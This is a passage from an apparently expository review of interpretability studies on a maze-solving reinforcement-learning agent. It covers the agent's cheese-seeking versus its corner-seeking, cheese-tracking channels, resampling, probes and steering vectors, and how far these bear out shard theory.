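The evidence for the effect is also thin. Removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers the three-feature model's accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. Removing the number of steps lowers it to 81.9%, and removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers it to 75.9%. When Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance did not lower accuracy. They also tried editing mazes by hand to change this distance alone, but such mazes are hard to make and the results were mixed.

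Grietzer and Turner claimed only weak evidence for this feature, and Turner regretted having made it a headline result in the first post. Mini and colleagues are more confident, describing the mouse's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness. The failed replication favours the more cautious verdict. A later study, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, found that cheese in an empty maze affects the mouse's moves mainly when the mouse is close to it, but the two kinds of distance are hard to separate without walls.

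### The networks trained on other cheese regions

Mini and colleagues used about 550 mazes per network to fit the same three-feature model to the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with smaller and larger cheese regions. They left out the networks trained with the two smallest regions because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

| Side of training region, in squares | Straight line, cheese to top-right square | Steps, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese |
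|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | +0.150 |
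| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is less consistent, with nine negative coefficients, three zeros and one positive. Its largest coefficient in magnitude, −0.745, is for the 5 by 5 network, which the team had picked for close study. Someone who had started with the network for region 11 or 12 might never have reported the effect.

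The row for the 5 by 5 network also shows how much the coefficients can vary between analyses. In this smaller sample, the coefficient for straight-line distance is about twice the one for the number of steps, while in the main analysis of the same network, the coefficient for the number of steps is slightly larger.

These networks also allow a rough test of the prediction that cheese far from the corner will have a stronger influence as the training region grows. If so, distance from the corner should matter less in networks trained with larger regions. Langosco and colleagues found that these networks reached randomly placed cheese more often. But the coefficient for distance from the corner does not shrink, averaging −1.59 for regions 3 to 8 and −1.74 for regions 10 to 15.

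This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the prediction. The coefficient measures how steeply cheese-seeking declines with distance from the corner, and a network can seek cheese more everywhere while the decline stays just as steep. The intercepts would help show whether this happened, but the paper does not report them for these networks. The results also do not settle what different training would produce. Some readers expect an agent trained on more varied cheese positions to simply seek cheese.

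### Long routes and random errors

Random errors may explain part of the effect of the number of steps, because they are more likely to spoil a long route even if the mouse's attraction to the cheese is constant. Forecaster D thought there was a 40% chance that they would explain all of the predictive power of the number of steps.

Grietzer and Turner have some evidence that an accumulation of errors along the route is not the full explanation. They edited large mazes by hand to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same. They then measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese, rather than whether the mouse arrived. This probability reliably fell as the route grew longer, which later errors cannot explain.

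Their regressions, however, used the outcome of the whole run, so random errors may still account for part of the coefficient for steps and might even affect the coefficient for straight-line distance. Suppose the mouse makes each move correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. The log-odds of success then fall by 0.83 when the route lengthens from five steps to ten, but by only 0.98 when it lengthens from ten to twenty. Logistic regression assumes that every extra step changes the log-odds by the same amount. Where that assumption fails, a closely correlated feature such as straight-line distance can account for some of the difference and appear to have its own influence.

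The team also saw signs of such curvature when, in reply to a reader, they mapped how often the mouse found the cheese at each position relative to the corner. The relationship was clear but not linear. Running the regression on the first-move probabilities at the decision square would fix this. Grietzer and Turner suspected that it would show the straight-line effect more clearly, but they did not do it because collecting the data would have taken too much work.

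### More than two influences

The regressions compare cheese with everything else, which was more varied than the team had assumed. They had expected the mouse to have one goal for the cheese and one for the top-right corner. But in the first maze they studied, the mouse often goes to neither and settles on the right-hand side, well below the 5 by 5 region where the cheese lay in training. The team at first treated such mazes as exceptions, but after finding several, they decided that the mouse's goals were richer than those two.

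A regression with a yes-or-no outcome cannot show how many influences there are, because it counts a mouse that reaches the corner, stops short of it or gets stuck in a dead end as the same result. The coefficients can show that cheese-seeking depends on context, but not what takes over when the mouse doesn't go for the cheese. To find that out, a tester has to record where the mouse ends up.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, recorded outcomes more fully for a new set of maze agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second object. After training, they tested the agents in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each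 object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then gave each object a single score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another as a function of the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This looks more like one stable ranking than a set of influences that change with context. But each result averages over many maze layouts, with objects at varying distances from the agent, so the scores could fit well even if distance strongly affected individual choices. Fitting the model to choices in individual mazes, with each object's distance included, would test the effect of context, like the test on the mouse.

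The behaviour of Brown and Young's agents depended on their training history, as shard theory would lead one to expect. After training on a second object, the agents still favoured the shape and colour of the first, even when the second stage of training rewarded neither.

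## Finding where an influence is represented in the network

The regressions show that the mouse's attraction to cheese varies with its situation, but many computations could produce the same behaviour. Shard theory is a claim about the computations that produce behaviour, so a tester has to look for them in the network's activations.

The simplest way to look for an influence is to draw the channels as pictures and find one that changes with the cheese. A tester can also subtract the activations for one image from those for another that differs in a single cue. The difference is an effect of the cue, though later layers may not use it. The tester can also train a probe to read a particular fact from the activations. None of these methods changes what the mouse does, so they can only suggest where an influence might be. Resampling tests such a suggestion by replacing some activations with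 those the network computed on another input and checking whether the mouse behaves differently.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The maze team started by running the network on each maze with and without its cheese and subtracting the activations at the layer with 128 channels, about halfway through the network. Peli Grietzer then looked through the channels that differed, using a maze editor that redrew the activations whenever he moved the cheese. In channel 55 he found positive activations where the cheese was, usually around 0.6, and negative ones, around −0.2, nearly everywhere else. When he moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

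Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels and found eleven that followed the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues call them the cheese-tracking channels. Together they contain 2,816 of the layer's 32,768 activations.

The team chose these channels by eye, so someone else might have chosen different ones. People can easily spot a bright patch that moves with the cheese, but they would probably miss a pattern spread thinly over dozens of channels. The method also needs a network with specialised channels, which *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* did not find in an agent with several targets.

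Inspection by eye can still work well if an intervention follows it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They labelled 59 as "path channels", which mark the moves that the agent or a box will make, and could not interpret 21 of the others. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier time steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels erased, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

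### How resampling works

Mini and colleagues hypothesised that the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only by passing on the cheese's position. They tested this with a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations can be swapped without changing behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the channels' values with those from any other maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's moves.

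The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the original maze and record its action probabilities.
2. Generate a donor maze with different walls but with the cheese at the same place in the image.
3. Run the network on the donor maze and save the eleven channels.
4. Run the network on the original maze again, stop at the middle layer, and overwrite the eleven channels with the saved values. Leave the other 117 channels alone.
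5. Let the network finish, and compare the new action probabilities with the old ones.
6. Repeat with a donor maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the hypothesis is right, the mouse should behave normally at step 5. At step 6 it should behave more as if the cheese were where it is in the donor maze.

Setting the channels to zero would be simpler, but it can give later layers a kind of input they never received in training, and the mouse might then behave differently only because the input is strange. In an extreme case of this, the team added random numbers, about as large as the changes that cheese causes, to the whole layer, and the mouse's moves became incoherent. Resampled values come from real mazes, although combining eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another is still unusual.

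### What resampling showed

Mini and colleagues resampled the channels in 200 mazes and checked whether the mouse's most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The hypothesis can be true even if the figure is only 40%. A mouse that was already heading for the corner will make the same move if the donor's cheese is no more attractive than the original. In the team's example mazes, the mouse went to the donor's cheese position when that position was near the top-right region, but ignored it when it was far away. When the donor's cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. So the channels seem to supply a position, and the effect on the mouse depends on where that position is. It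 is disputed whether the channels represent a belief about the cheese or part of a motivation to reach it, and experiments on channel 55 bear on this question.

The 11% is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts no change at all. Some of these cases may be near ties, in which a slight disturbance is enough to change the most probable action. But Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position.

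They also measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average, this time over every open square in 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels from the remaining 117.

| | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

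The position of the donor's cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But Mini and colleagues found these results weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels should have almost no effect when the cheese's position stays the same, but most of the effect remains. The figure is 0.88%, which is higher than the 0.60% for channels they had made no claim about.

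The team suggests that it may have picked channels that affect the mouse's moves more strongly in general, so that any disturbance to them has a larger effect. A comparison of two channels fits this explanation. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and by 0.31% with it in a random place. For channel 52, which the team picked at random, both figures were 0.06%.

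The average also hides where the changes occur. If a maze has 100 open squares, and resampling changes the probabilities by 80% at one junction and not at all elsewhere, the average change is 0.8%, yet the mouse may now go to a different part of the maze. In most corridors only one direction makes sense wherever the cheese is, so averaging over every square makes the effect look smaller. The results from the decision squares are better evidence about the mouse's choices.

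### Probing the mouse in empty mazes

The later study of the mouse in empty mazes, which were 15 by 15 squares with no inner walls, used probes to find where the network stops representing distant cheese. Without cheese, the mouse clearly favoured the top right only near the maze's edges and corners, and its moves in the middle looked arbitrary. Cheese placed in any of the four corners or near the centre changed the mouse's moves mainly nearby.

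Early layers process the whole image, so a probe should easily detect cheese there. Late layers are closer to the choice of action, so a probe should fail there when the mouse is too far away for the cheese to affect its moves. The study therefore predicted that the probe's accuracy would drop suddenly at whichever layer determines whether the mouse pursues the cheese.

It trained logistic regressions to tell whether cheese was present, using the network's activations as inputs instead of the maze distances used in the earlier regressions. The data covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions, and half the examples contained no cheese. The results contradicted the prediction, as the probes were perfectly accurate at most layers and still about 90% accurate at the policy output. The activations therefore showed whether cheese was present even when the mouse behaved as if there were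 none.

Subtracting activations gave a different result. The study put cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away along the diagonal and measured how much the cheese changed each layer. In the early layers, the change was about the same wherever the mouse was. From the third block onwards, it was larger when the mouse was close to the cheese and much smaller once it was about four diagonal squares away. This difference was greatest in the fully connected layer that feeds the two outputs. The pattern matches the mouse's behaviour, but it does not show that the late layers cause the dependence on distance, because activations just before the output have to change whenever the action probabilities do.

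The presence of cheese can be read almost everywhere in the network, but the size of its effect depends on distance only in the later layers. This is compatible with a contextual influence, but it also means that probing for cheese is a poor way to find such an influence.

### Why a probe can succeed so easily

Cheese in an empty maze is easy to detect from the image itself, so a probe's high accuracy on the network's activations is little evidence of what the network has learned. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in their study of another Sokoban agent. They compared probes trained on the agent's activations with baseline probes trained on the raw input, which was a symbolic description of the board. They also kept the probes small, with as few as 160 parameters, to limit how much a probe could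 compute itself. The probes on activations predicted the agent's future moves far better than the baseline did, so the network must have done some of the computation needed to predict them.

The architecture also helps, because shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to its output, which carries information forward whether or not those layers use it. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, probed a different network trained on the same maze game for cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any. At the points where a block's input had been added to its output, the probes scored between 99.88% and 100% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. On the output of the layers inside the blocks, before the addition, they scored between 0% and 69%. The shortcuts seem to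 carry the information about cheese forward, rather than each block computing it again.

Distance is harder to predict than presence because it depends on where both the mouse and the cheese are. The empty-maze study trained probes to predict the straight-line distance between them, and probes on early layers did poorly. At the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a probe with access to 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance. Probes in the third block did well with far fewer activations.

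Here too, some of the accuracy may come from the probe itself. An empty 15 by 15 maze allows only about 50,000 arrangements of mouse and cheese, which is few for a probe with 10,000 weights. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a more flexible probe estimated the travel time to a goal in a maze almost perfectly, scoring between 0.997 and 0.999, whether it received a learned representation, the goal's raw coordinates or a random scrambling of them. A strong probe can work out the distance from any input that identifies the goal's position, so its high scores can be misleading. The mouse study used simpler, linear probes, so the improvement from the network's early layers to its middle layers is still informative.

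### Information the network has but does not use

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a probe's success can mislead in two ways. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the fact of interest, or the later layers may never use the fact.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of unused information. When a language model picked the wrong value for a variable, a probe on its final layer could still recover the correct value 73.9% of the time.

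Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the output of a network that counts the objects in an image. The network divides the image into a grid of patches and keeps a set of activations for each. They replaced the activations for an object in a one-object image with those for the same object in a two-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, even though probes had trouble reading the count from those activations. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the activations had no effect. If the maze team had relied only on probes, they could have picked a layer that no longer affected the network's behaviour or missed one that did.

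A probe that detects features the model uses may also rely on features that matter little to the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a language model is processing a true or a false statement. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and removed some of them. Removing sixteen features that strongly affected both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% of the answers, and removing a larger set of such features changed up to 27%. Removing sixteen features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing sixteen random ones changed 1%.

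An intervention can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Bush and colleagues converted their probes into directions and added them to the Sokoban agent's activations, trying to make it take a long route when a short one was available. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. Nobody has reported the same test for the distance probes on the mouse. If adding the direction for "cheese is near" made the mouse turn towards distant cheese, that would be much better evidence of a contextual influence than the probe's accuracy.

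### What one activation can depend on

A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions, so a pixel's effect spreads outwards layer by layer. The part of the image that can affect a given activation is called that activation's receptive field. By the middle layer of the mouse network, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 (5 by 5) of the 256 positions in a channel. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect about 100 (10 by 10), because its effect can spread in every direction.

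This limits what the cheese-tracking channels can represent. Far from the cheese, their values can depend only on nearby walls and corridors. In channel 55, these values are mostly negative. If later layers relied on them, resampling activations from a maze with the same cheese position but different walls should have changed the mouse's behaviour a good deal, but it usually did not.

The 16 positions along each side of a channel cover 25 maze squares, so a receptive field 10 positions wide covers about 16 squares. In a full-sized maze, no single activation at this layer can depend on both cheese in the bottom left and walls in the top right, so the network must combine that information in later layers. But a mouse and cheese a few squares apart can affect the same activation, even if a wall makes the route between them very long. This could be how straight-line distance affects the mouse's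 choice, if it does.

Receptive fields may also explain why probes in the empty mazes needed only one activation to detect cheese reliably at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels. When the study restricted its probes to the most informative activations, they needed more than 100 at the first residual block and more than 50 at the second. A 15 by 15 maze covers fewer than 10 positions on each side of a channel, so one activation near the centre can depend on cheese almost anywhere in the maze. No activation at this layer could do that in a 25 by 25 maze, so the result doesn't show that the network has a single activation for "there is cheese somewhere".

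None of the eleven channels represents the attraction to the corner. That influence is harder to find by comparing images, because a tester can remove the cheese from a maze but not the top-right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network that correspond to moving up, down, left or right. These channels often favour the route to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. They show the outcome of the choice, so they are useful for tracing it back through the network, but they do not by themselves reveal a separate corner influence.

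### Why the list of channels is incomplete

The representation is redundant because eleven channels carry much the same information. If a tester disables one channel and the mouse still finds the cheese, that channel could still be relevant, because the other ten may make up for its loss. Redundancy also makes it hard to tell when the list of channels is complete.

Mini and colleagues checked by comparing ways of drawing the mouse to a chosen square. They removed the cheese and raised the activations at the matching position, either in channel 55 alone or in all eleven channels. In a separate condition, they left the activations alone and put the cheese on the square. They scored each method by the probabilities that the network gave to the moves on the direct route:

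score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves. Taking the nth root gives a typical probability per move, so long routes do not score lower just because they are long. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 for channel 55 and 0.695 for all eleven channels. This difference compounds with each move. If every move on a ten-step route had these probabilities, the mouse would follow the whole route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time for channel 55 and 2.6% of the time for all eleven channels.

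Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that do not pass through these eleven channels. This is plausible, since they chose the channels by eye and looked at only one layer. But real cheese produces a particular pattern in each channel, whereas the edit raised a single number per channel to a value that the team tuned by hand. If this imitation was crude, moving the cheese might work better even if the edit covered every relevant channel.

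Resampling could separate the two explanations. A tester would take two copies of one maze with the cheese in different places and transfer only the eleven channels from one copy to the other. If the list were complete, the mouse should behave exactly as if someone had moved the cheese. Any remaining attraction to the original cheese would have to come through the other 117 channels. The tester could add these to the transfer a few at a time until the attraction disappeared.

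## Suppressing and amplifying an influence

If the network contains a separate cheese-seeking influence, a tester should be able to weaken it while the mouse is running, and perhaps strengthen it too. The maze team tried both with steering vectors. In January 2023, the first edit the team tried succeeded in weakening it. The reverse edit, meant to strengthen it, did nothing, and the likely reason limits what the successful edit can show about shards.

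### How to make and apply the cheese vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a maze with the mouse on its starting square, and record the 32,768 activations at the middle layer.
2. Erase the cheese from the image, change nothing else, and record the same activations again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the cheese vector for that maze.
4. Each time the network chooses a move in that maze, stop it at the same layer, add the cheese vector multiplied by a coefficient α, and let it finish.

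As a formula, with A for the activations:

A′(mouse here, cheese) = A(mouse here, cheese) + α × [A(mouse at start, cheese) − A(mouse at start, no cheese)]

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and +1 adds it. In the imaginary network with two activations, the vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse has since walked to the top-right corner, where the network computes (0, 0) with the cheese still in view. Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the later layers compute the move from those numbers instead of from (0, 0).

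On the starting square, subtraction trivially turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2), so the mouse must act exactly as if the cheese were gone. Mini and colleagues point out that this need not hold on other squares, because they record the vector with the mouse in the bottom-left corner and then apply it throughout the maze. In the example, (−1, −1) matches the activations without cheese only if the network would compute those values for a mouse in the top-right corner of a maze with no cheese.

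Subtracting the vector can differ from erasing the cheese only when the cheese is near the mouse or its starting square, because each activation at this layer depends on only part of the image. If that part leaves out the cheese, the vector is zero there. If it includes the cheese but neither the mouse nor the starting square, moving the mouse doesn't change the activation, and subtraction gives exactly the value for a maze without cheese. The result can differ only for activations that depend on both the cheese and one of the mouse's two positions. Given the size of the receptive fields, this requires the cheese to be within about 16 squares of one of those positions, both horizontally and vertically. In a large maze where the cheese is farther than that from both, subtracting the vector is equivalent to erasing the cheese. At most decision squares the mouse is closer to the cheese, so the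 effect of subtraction there has to be found by experiment.

Turner tried subtracting the vector at every available layer and kept the layer where the result looked interesting. He later recalled that subtraction did not really work at the others, though he had not rechecked. That would be surprising for earlier layers that carry all the information forward, because their receptive fields are smaller and subtraction there should come even closer to erasing the cheese.

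### What subtraction did

Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector in 100 mazes and measured the move probabilities at the decision square. The median probability of the first step towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to the move towards the corner. The probability of the cheese step rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Other values of α made little difference.

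The mouse still navigated well after the cheese vector was subtracted, which suggests that damage to the network was not why it missed the cheese. Random numbers of similar size had made its moves incoherent. However, they covered the whole layer, while the cheese vector is zero outside the region that the cheese can affect, so the random edit may have done more harm because it was more widespread.

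A cheese vector from a different maze makes a fairer control, since it has the same kind of structure. The game generates each maze from a number, so "maze 0" always has the same walls and cheese position. The vector from maze 0 had no effect in maze 3, but it worked in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place in the image. In the team's trials, vectors often transferred between mazes when the cheese positions were no more than two squares apart in each direction, and usually failed otherwise.

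Turner then tried the method on the fourteen other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had avoided seeing results from them, and he gave an 80% chance that subtraction would visibly work in at least seven. Judging by eye from plots of the mouse's moves, he concluded that it worked in thirteen, although the result for the 2 by 2 region was ambiguous because that network rarely goes to the cheese anyway. The remaining network, trained with cheese always in the exact corner, never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress. He did not repeat the measurements that the team made on the main network, but the results still make it unlikely that the effect is an accident of one training run.

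### A vector for the top-right corner

A sceptical colleague told Turner that if this kind of arithmetic was as useful as he believed, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner had tried to find others in January and failed. By March he had a better lead, because Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when the open squares there extend closer to the true corner of the grid.

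Turner made two copies of a maze, one of them with an extra path leading to the extreme top right. He recorded the activations for both with the mouse on its starting square, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the other's to get a "top-right vector". He thought this first attempt had a 30% chance of working, and it did. In maze 0, the unedited mouse stops well short of the top-right corner, but adding the vector sends it all the way there. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely to move towards the corner at the decision square.

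The size of the coefficient mattered less than one might expect. In maze 0, a coefficient of 0.5 had a small effect and 1 had a strong one. At 5 and 10, the mouse was still more inclined to go up the right-hand column, and it otherwise behaved fairly sensibly. At 20 its behaviour broke down, and it tended to go down or left from every square. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had none in maze 1, which is 3 by 3 squares.

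The vector from maze 0 also worked in maze 2. In maze 28 it sent the mouse up and then right, but not quite to the corner. The vector from tiny maze 1 drew the mouse to the middle of the larger maze 60. Small mazes sit in the centre of the image, so the top-right corner of maze 1 lies near the centre of maze 60. The result makes more sense if the vector marks a particular place in the image, as the cheese vector seems to. A vector for "go to the top right" should have sent the mouse to the top right of maze 60.

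One reader proposed that the top-right vector changes what the network perceives but not its values. Suppose the mouse values each square at x + y, its distance right plus its distance up, and adds 10 for cheese. Cheese at (6, 4) is then worth 6 + 4 + 10 = 20, so the mouse goes to it if the best other square it can reach is (12, 6), worth 18. If the vector makes the network register an open path to (12, 12), worth 24, the mouse heads for that corner instead, although its values have not changed. Mini and colleagues prefer to say that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. Both accounts predict the basic result. The reader's account fits more directly with how Turner made the vector, since the two mazes differed only in whether the path was there. Turner also found that the corner had to be reachable and that an isolated open square there was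 not enough.

### Steering with a single activation

The cheese vector changes thousands of activations at once. Channel 55 allowed a finer edit because its activations form a positive patch wherever the cheese is. Turner suspected that moving the patch would move the mouse. To test this, the team chose a target square in the maze and set the single activation at the matching position in the channel's 16 by 16 grid to +5.5 on every step. Real cheese usually produces an activation of about 0.6. The positions match only approximately because the grid is coarser than the maze.

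The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation, and in some mazes it ignored the real cheese to get there. The team also replaced the whole channel with an artificial one, set to 5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. This steered the mouse about as well, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less, presumably because the edit erased the patch that marked the cheese. The result agrees with the resampling evidence that the channel's negative values matter little.

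To measure how well the edit works, Mini and colleagues used the per-move score described earlier, which they call the normalised path probability. Suppose a route has ten steps, and the mouse makes nine of the moves with probability 0.95 but takes the right turn at one junction with probability only 0.05. The score is

(0.95⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10) = 0.0315^(1/10) ≈ 0.71

The mouse follows the whole route only about 3% of the time, even though this score looks respectable. If an edit raises the probability at the junction to 0.95, the score rises to 0.95 and the mouse completes the route 60% of the time. A modest change in the score can therefore mean a large change in where the mouse goes. The averages given earlier for channel 55 and for all eleven channels are useful for comparing edits, but they are not success rates.

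The score also depended heavily on the target's position, which the averages don't show. The team edited seven of the more effective channels and grouped the targets by their distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The score was about 0.9 for targets on that path and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it. Part of this decline is unrelated to the edit, because the unedited mouse seldom leaves the path either. The team therefore divided each score by the unedited mouse's score. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped throughout, but often not enough to bring the mouse to the target. When a reader of the post by Mini and colleagues asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed, without having run the numbers, that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

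Like real cheese, then, an edited activation attracts the mouse less when it is far from the top right.

### Why adding the cheese vector does nothing

Adding the cheese vector changed almost nothing over the same 100 mazes. The team had at first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse keener on cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector was just as ineffective. Turner wrote that he did not know why.

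Adding the vector had a much weaker effect than subtracting it, and a lack of room for improvement only partly explains this. In half the mazes, the probability of the cheese step was already above 0.81 and could not rise much, but in others it could have risen much further. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability from 0.81 to 0.03, a shift of about −4.9 in log-odds. If adding it had an equal and opposite effect, a mouse with a 20% chance of turning towards the cheese would have a 97% chance after the edit, but no increase close to that size occurred.

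Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network. On this view, the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain place. Subtracting it removes that information, while adding it makes no difference because the network already has the information. This explains why a vector transfers only to mazes with cheese in nearly the same place, since hiding cheese in one place doesn't hide it in another.

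The idea also predicts that subtracting the vector with the cheese present will have the same effect as erasing the cheese from the maze. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse's action probabilities under the two interventions were practically identical across the whole of mazes 0 and 12, but differed in maze 7. They concluded that hiding the cheese approximates the vector's effect well but does not fully account for it.

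The size of maze 7 may explain the exception. It is only 5 by 5 squares, so the mouse is always close enough to the cheese for both to affect the same activations. In that case, subtraction can differ from erasing the cheese. If this is right, the mismatch should be larger in small mazes and wherever the mouse is near the cheese. A tester could check this by measuring the mismatch at every square in all 100 mazes.

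The typical values in channel 55 suggest why the two directions differ. At the cheese's position, the activation is about 0.6 with cheese and, judging by the rest of the channel, about −0.2 without it, so the vector's entry there is about 0.8. Subtracting the vector gives −0.2, a value that later layers often received in training. Adding it gives 1.4, more than twice the usual value for cheese. No maze contained twice the usual cheese, so training never rewarded the network for responding more strongly to a doubled signal.

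The +5.5 edit seems to contradict this, since a high value steered the mouse better than a normal one. But the other ten channels register no cheese at the edited location, so channel 55 may need an exaggerated value to compensate. When the team edited all eleven channels together, the best value was only +1.0 in each.

The same reasoning would explain the top-right vector. The original mazes have no extra path to the corner, so subtracting the signal for that path removes nothing, while adding it supplies something new. Two experiments would test this explanation. Adding the cheese vector in a copy of the maze without cheese should draw the mouse to the square where the cheese would be, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that does have the extra path should make the corner less attractive.

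Some results from the other networks do not match this pattern. In maze 0, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the network trained with a 6 by 6 region, even though subtracting it affected that network and the 5 by 5 one in much the same way. In the 14 by 14 network, subtraction seemed to make the mouse weakly avoid the cheese. If subtraction only hid the cheese, the mouse should be neither attracted nor repelled. Turner suspected that the coefficient was too large for that network. These observations come from single mazes, but they suggest that the later layers of some networks can respond to signals above or below the normal range.

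Another reader thought the asymmetry might be part of the more general puzzle of why a vector's effect is not proportional to its coefficient. The reader proposed adding the vector to the input of the next few layers, increasing its coefficient steadily from negative to positive, and plotting how their output changes. A curve that is steep below zero and flat above it would show that the cheese vector's effect levels off in those layers. If the curve were straight, the cause would have to lie later in the network.

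If Grietzer is broadly right, the fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is weaker evidence for shard theory than it first appears. Any agent that responds to cheese will stop when it can't detect the cheese, whether it has several shards, a set of shallow rules or a single ranking of outcomes. Subtraction shows that the attraction depends on information at the middle layer and that a simple edit can remove that information, but not that the network has a separate adjustable strength for cheese-seeking.

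### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to reach it

The post by Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as possibly part of a cheese subshard, and so part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. One reader objected that the channel might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, which should change when someone moves the cheese. An edit to the channel that redirects the mouse may therefore give it a false belief about the cheese's location without changing what it wants.

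Turner replied that he would count a change in where the agent "thinks" the cheese is as a change to its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the agent to a target, which depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. He argued that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that are not themselves motivations, and that one of them will register where the cheese is. On this view, looking for the motivation in a single operation is bound to feel odd.

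Grietzer's answer depended more on evidence. He thought that different channels start different computations that each encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Ulisse Mini used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. Turner cited these differences as evidence that the cheese-shard has the kind of subshards he had expected.

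Turner's reply settles the matter largely by definition. If "motivation" includes the information that directs it, then editing that information changes the motivation, but the same would be true of a planner with a map. Grietzer's reply could separate the two views, because a plain record of the cheese's position gives no reason to expect several channels that act under different conditions. But the evidence for it comes mainly from a few example mazes. A stronger test would resample each channel separately, plot where in the maze the mouse's choices change, and check whether each channel's pattern stays the same in new mazes.

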